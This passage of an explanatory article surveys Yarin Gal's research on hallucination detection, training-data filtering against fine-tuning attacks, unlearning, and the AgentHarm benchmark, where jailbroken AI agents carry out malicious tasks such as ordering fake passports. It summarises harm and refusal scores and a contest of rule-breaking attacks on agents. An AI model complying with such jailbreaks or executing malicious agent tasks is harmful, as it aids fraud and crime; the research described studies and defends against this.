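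Janiak and colleagues also found that, with examples in the prompt, the average length of the sampled answers detected errors nearly as well as semantic entropy, scoring 0.721 against 0.773 on Llama and 0.713 against 0.732 on Mistral. They counted refusals as wrong, and a refusal is usually longer than a one-word answer, which may have helped the length measure. Even so, semantic entropy's advantage is small for a method that also has to compare the meanings of all those answers.

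In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) evaluated 22 detection methods on 12 open models and found that most established ones performed near chance once they removed giveaways in the test data. The consistent exceptions were two classifiers trained on hidden states with labelled examples. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines semantic entropy with a probe for correctness in one risk score. A probe trained on labelled examples can catch consistent errors that semantic entropy misses, but Farquhar and colleagues had found that this kind of classifier gets worse on unfamiliar questions.

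Gal has since co-written a critique of the field, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), which re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. It found that the detectors flagged answers like "I'm not sure" more readily than confident errors, although readers can already see that such answers are doubtful. As models learn to express doubt more often, the errors that remain are mostly confident ones, which give measures based on a model's output the least signal to detect.

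The paper also uses "confabulation" differently, to mean a confident error that persists despite any rewording or change to the instructions or sampling settings. If any of these changes produces the right answer, the error is instead a "semantic illusion". The sotorasib error would probably be a semantic illusion, because the model sometimes answers correctly. Kim and colleagues found signals based on meaning most useful for semantic illusions, and signals from hidden states most useful for what they call confabulations.

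False claims can also be harder to detect in long answers. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims that immediately followed it. The later claims were almost four times as numerous, and their semantic entropy was 28–34% lower. Once a false claim is part of the text, the model's next words depend on it, and repeated samples may agree on details that fit it. The procedure in *Nature* for long texts also puts the preceding text in the prompt, so it may have the same weakness.

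Chakrabarti credits Kalai and colleagues with the standard explanation of hallucinations, which is that training leaves gaps in a model's knowledge. Semantic entropy is well suited to detecting these errors, since a model with no stored answer is likely to produce varied guesses. It is less suited to detecting errors that build on an earlier error, or those that Simhi and colleagues found on questions the model could answer.

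There is much less evidence on reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering. Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) note in *SelfCheck-Eval* that the only maths in the Nature study was at elementary-school level. Two long solutions can share most of their steps and end with different answers, or take different routes to the same answer, so it is unclear which solutions a program should group together. Comparing only the final answers would be simpler, but it would miss faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right number. Tests on newer models have also mostly used small open-weight models or GPT-4o, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

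## Research on safeguards, and Gal's public statements about frontier models

A model's safeguards have to withstand people who want harmful answers, and if the weights are public, those people can also retrain the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), researchers from AISI, OATML and EleutherAI tried to protect open-weight models by keeping dangerous knowledge out of their training data. The paper credits Stella Biderman of EleutherAI with the original idea, and Biderman, Irving and Gal with "extensive advising".

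### Filtering the training data

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can screen users' prompts and the model's answers. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the project, argues that refusal training and input filters are plausible defences only in that setting. Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it by training it further on text they choose. Earlier defences failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because safety training mostly suppresses knowledge that is still in the model.

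The problem has become more urgent since. In 2025 the best open-weight models were reportedly six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. By December 2026 Sebastian Raschka put the gap at about three months, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

The filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. More than 90% of documents pass at this stage, at very little cost.
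2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted material. The program discards those above a threshold.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. For the "strong" filter, they skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word list caught, about 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. For the "weak" filter, they used the classifier in the final phase only, which cut the share discarded in that phase to 5%. The University of Oxford's press release, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* (2025), overstates how precise the filtering was when it states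 that the team could remove "only the relevant materials", around 8–9% of the dataset. Those percentages come from the word list alone, which also catches harmless biology.

The team tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that hides the options and checks which answer the model gives the highest probability. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

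The main alternative was circuit breaking, which alters a finished model so that dangerous text disrupts its internal activity. Before any tampering, the two defences worked about equally well. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing biology for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, more than ten times as long as earlier defences had lasted. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous topics.

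Even ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to do a hundred steps could probably do thousands. They expect that getting suitable text would be harder than running the training. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make, and the researchers think truly hazardous material would be even harder to assemble. They did not test how much of it an attacker would need.

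The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use a fact it never learned if the prompt supplies it. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and tested the models on 1,000 of them with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage, so a search tool could undo much of the protection. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, and combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. No combination of defences withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

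O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage could read it themselves. This answer is good for a single fact, but weaker when a capable model can explain and connect a hundred papers. They also think the weakness could be useful in closed models, where a company could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Other researchers had previously removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien mentions a later Anthropic paper with similar findings on filtering out knowledge. But the models in *Deep Ignorance* were weaker than other open models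 of their size and had not been trained as chatbots or agents.

### When harmless facts add up

Seven months earlier, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which Gal co-wrote, had given a reason to doubt that removing knowledge could ever be enough. The paper is about unlearning in finished models, but much of its argument also applies to filtering.

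Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge from capabilities. A fact is fairly local, so a developer can at least identify what to remove, but a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, each of which may be harmless. A model that has lost a particular method for attacking computers might reconstruct it from ordinary programming concepts. Preventing this would require removing those concepts too, which would make the model useless to programmers.

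Removing knowledge can also weaken other protections. For example, a model without knowledge of security flaws may fail to detect one in the code it writes. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning is most promising for privacy, where the aim is to remove specific data about a person.

Their argument rests mainly on examples, and they did not measure how often a model reconstructs knowledge it has lost. *Deep Ignorance* made progress on another problem they raised, that models quickly relearn what they have unlearned. It could not settle whether models can work out missing facts by combining what they still know, because its model had 6.9 billion parameters and modest abilities, and may be unable to work out facts that a much stronger model could.

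### AgentHarm

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out a task in several steps. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests whether agents will carry out plainly malicious tasks. The company Gray Swan AI and AISI collaborated on the work, and Gal and Xander Davies were the last two authors.

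The benchmark has 110 basic tasks, ten in each of 11 categories of harm, including fraud, cybercrime, harassment and terrorism. Each task has a detailed and a more open-ended version, each with or without a hint about which tool to use first, for a total of 440. One task is to find a seller of fake passports and email an order. All the tools are simulated, so no email is sent.

Scoring depends on how much of the task the agent completes. For the passport order, a program checks that the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address, and a language model judges only whether the email asks for the passport. Earlier tests had often counted any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the jailbreak had left the model too impaired to do harm. The researchers also wrote a harmless version of each task to measure the agents' ordinary competence.

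They ran the tasks as plain requests, then again with a jailbreak originally written for chatbots:

| Model | Harm score, plain request | Refusals, plain request | Harm score, jailbreak | Refusals, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.5% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |

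The jailbreak barely reduced competence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% with the jailbreak on the tasks it did not refuse, almost the same as its 82% on the harmless tasks. Adding a simple instruction to refuse harmful requests cut GPT-4o's score under the jailbreak from 72.7% to 9.5%, but Mistral's only from 80.5% to 79.5%. Andriushchenko and colleagues had not adapted the jailbreak to this instruction, so a determined attacker might do better.

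The tasks are fairly easy and only in English, and the user cannot send a second message. Researchers still cite the benchmark, for example in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). But its 2024 scores are for models that developers have since replaced, so they are a poor guide to how often agents in late 2026 refuse.

Gal has also co-written papers on defeating safeguards. One of them, listed by OATML, is about a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 of the attempts succeeded.

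### Gal on what a test can show

Gal gave his own views on testing in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, an essay dated 11 March 2024. By then he had been in government for six months, and he described his work there as helping the evaluation teams define research questions, refine their protocols and find faults in their methods. He added that the essay was not about AISI.

The essay begins with Volkswagen, whose cars switched to a low-pollution mode during laboratory tests. Gal concludes that a tester should always assume somebody wants to beat the test. He had seen this in a competition for programs that find tumours in brain scans. A rule that penalised only false alarms would have given top marks to a program that never reported a tumour, so the organisers kept revising the rules. Some participants still found a flaw in the arithmetic that inflated their scores.

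He then imagines a company testing a cooking assistant for misuse by asking how to take chips out of a fryer and how to take a cake out of an oven. The assistant answers both safely. When the tester adds that the kitchen has no utensils, the assistant suggests using fingers for the chips, so the measured risk becomes one out of two. If the tester says there are no gloves either, it becomes two out of two. Only the tester's effort has changed. Gal concludes that such a test gives a lower bound on the risk, and that nobody can know the true risk, since someone else could always try harder. AgentHarm includes a real example. At a more random sampling setting, GPT-4o's average score with the jailbreak was 70.7%, but 83.7% when the researchers took the best of five attempts at each task.

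Gal says that testers can also set an upper bound on the risk by removing flaws that exaggerate it, such as tuning an attack on the same questions used to measure its success. He limits this bound to a fixed set of attacks, so it offers no assurance about untried ones. He recommends that different people do the two jobs, because an attacker wants the measured risk to go up, while a careful designer keeps finding reasons to bring it down. O'Brien and colleagues later cited the essay when they warned that stronger attacks might succeed against their filtered models.

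### Other public statements

Gal's other statements about large models are brief, and many come from announcements of his own research. On 27 June 2021 OATML published his blog post *Why I Wouldn't Trust OpenAI's CLIP to Drive My Car*, about a model that links images with text. In its summary, he warns that massive models trained on web data "might be harmful to your downstream application", because their robustness depends on how their makers selected the data.

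"Getting answers from LLMs is cheap, but reliability is the biggest bottleneck," Gal said in June 2024, when the semantic entropy paper appeared in *Nature*. The quote is from the University of Oxford press release *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, in which Farquhar also warned that the most dangerous failures come when a system is "confident and systematic". Christ Church's article from the same month, *AI ‘hallucination’ research led by Yarin Gal and team appears in Nature*, quotes Gal on "an urgent need" for research that "measures and mitigates emerging risks from generative AI", but does not specify which risks he meant.

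AI Security Forum's *Workshops* also lists Gal as the host of a session called "Questions & Directions in Frontier Model Security", with no description beyond the title.

In a University of Oxford press release about *Deep Ignorance* on 12 August 2025, Gal said that research on safeguards had made great progress but that open-weight models were "a remaining massive challenge". He called the study "a significant stride". Casper, his co-author, went further in the same release, saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. Gal's wording fits the paper better, because the filtered models used dangerous information well when it was in the prompt.

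Gal has no known public position on whether AI could cause human extinction or escape human control, unlike Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI companies, who signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for reducing the risk of extinction to be "a global priority". The adversaries in his essay's examples are people and companies, and he does not discuss a model that deceives its testers for reasons of its own. AISI studied loss of control while he worked there, but an institute's research programme is weak evidence of one director's opinions, as are papers with ten or twenty authors.

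### Search methods and the abilities of models

Gal's most relevant recent work on what models can do is *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), which examined systems that use a language model to search for better computer programs. The model writes programs, a checker scores them, and the system gives promising ones back to the model to improve. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used this approach to improve several results in mathematics. In one typical problem, the program must output the positions and sizes of 26 circles that fit inside a square without overlapping, and the score is the sum of their radii.

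Such systems can run to thousands of lines of code. Gideoni and colleagues compared one of them, ShinkaEvolve, with two simple methods. The first generates many independent programs with the model and keeps the best. The second shows the model earlier programs chosen at random from those that ran successfully, regardless of how good they were. Each method had a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems and used Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

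The first simple method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second did so on six. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so the exact counts could be due to luck, but the simple methods also performed well in machine learning competitions and on other optimisation problems. The second method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine, probably for much less money. AlphaEvolve was far ahead on another of the nine, finding how many spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions (593 against 438).

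How people set up the problem made a larger difference. For one inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods tested had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. Hints in the prompt also mattered, as ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with expert advice and in one of three without it.

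Gideoni and colleagues write that the search space sets a "performance ceiling", meaning the best score available within one formulation of a problem. Their comparison holds the language model roughly constant and varies the scaffolding around it, so it doesn't test what a stronger model would do with the same scaffolding or almost none. Existing systems leave reformulating the problem to people, and they recommend changing this. They did not find that models are incapable of reformulation. They also cite 2026 work by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems.

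A proof from November 2026 makes it even harder to read the paper as showing a limit on AI. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Its system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). People had stated the conjecture, but finding a proof takes much more than adjusting a list of numbers to raise a score.

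The proof also bears on Gal's remark about reliability. Scott Aaronson reported that month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that Lean, a program that checks each logical step, had certified the proof. Because Lean rejects invalid proofs, mathematicians can use a model that is often wrong. Most legal and medical questions have no such checker, so the confident errors that Kim and colleagues described are hard to catch. Reliability is still a serious bottleneck there, whether or not it is the biggest.
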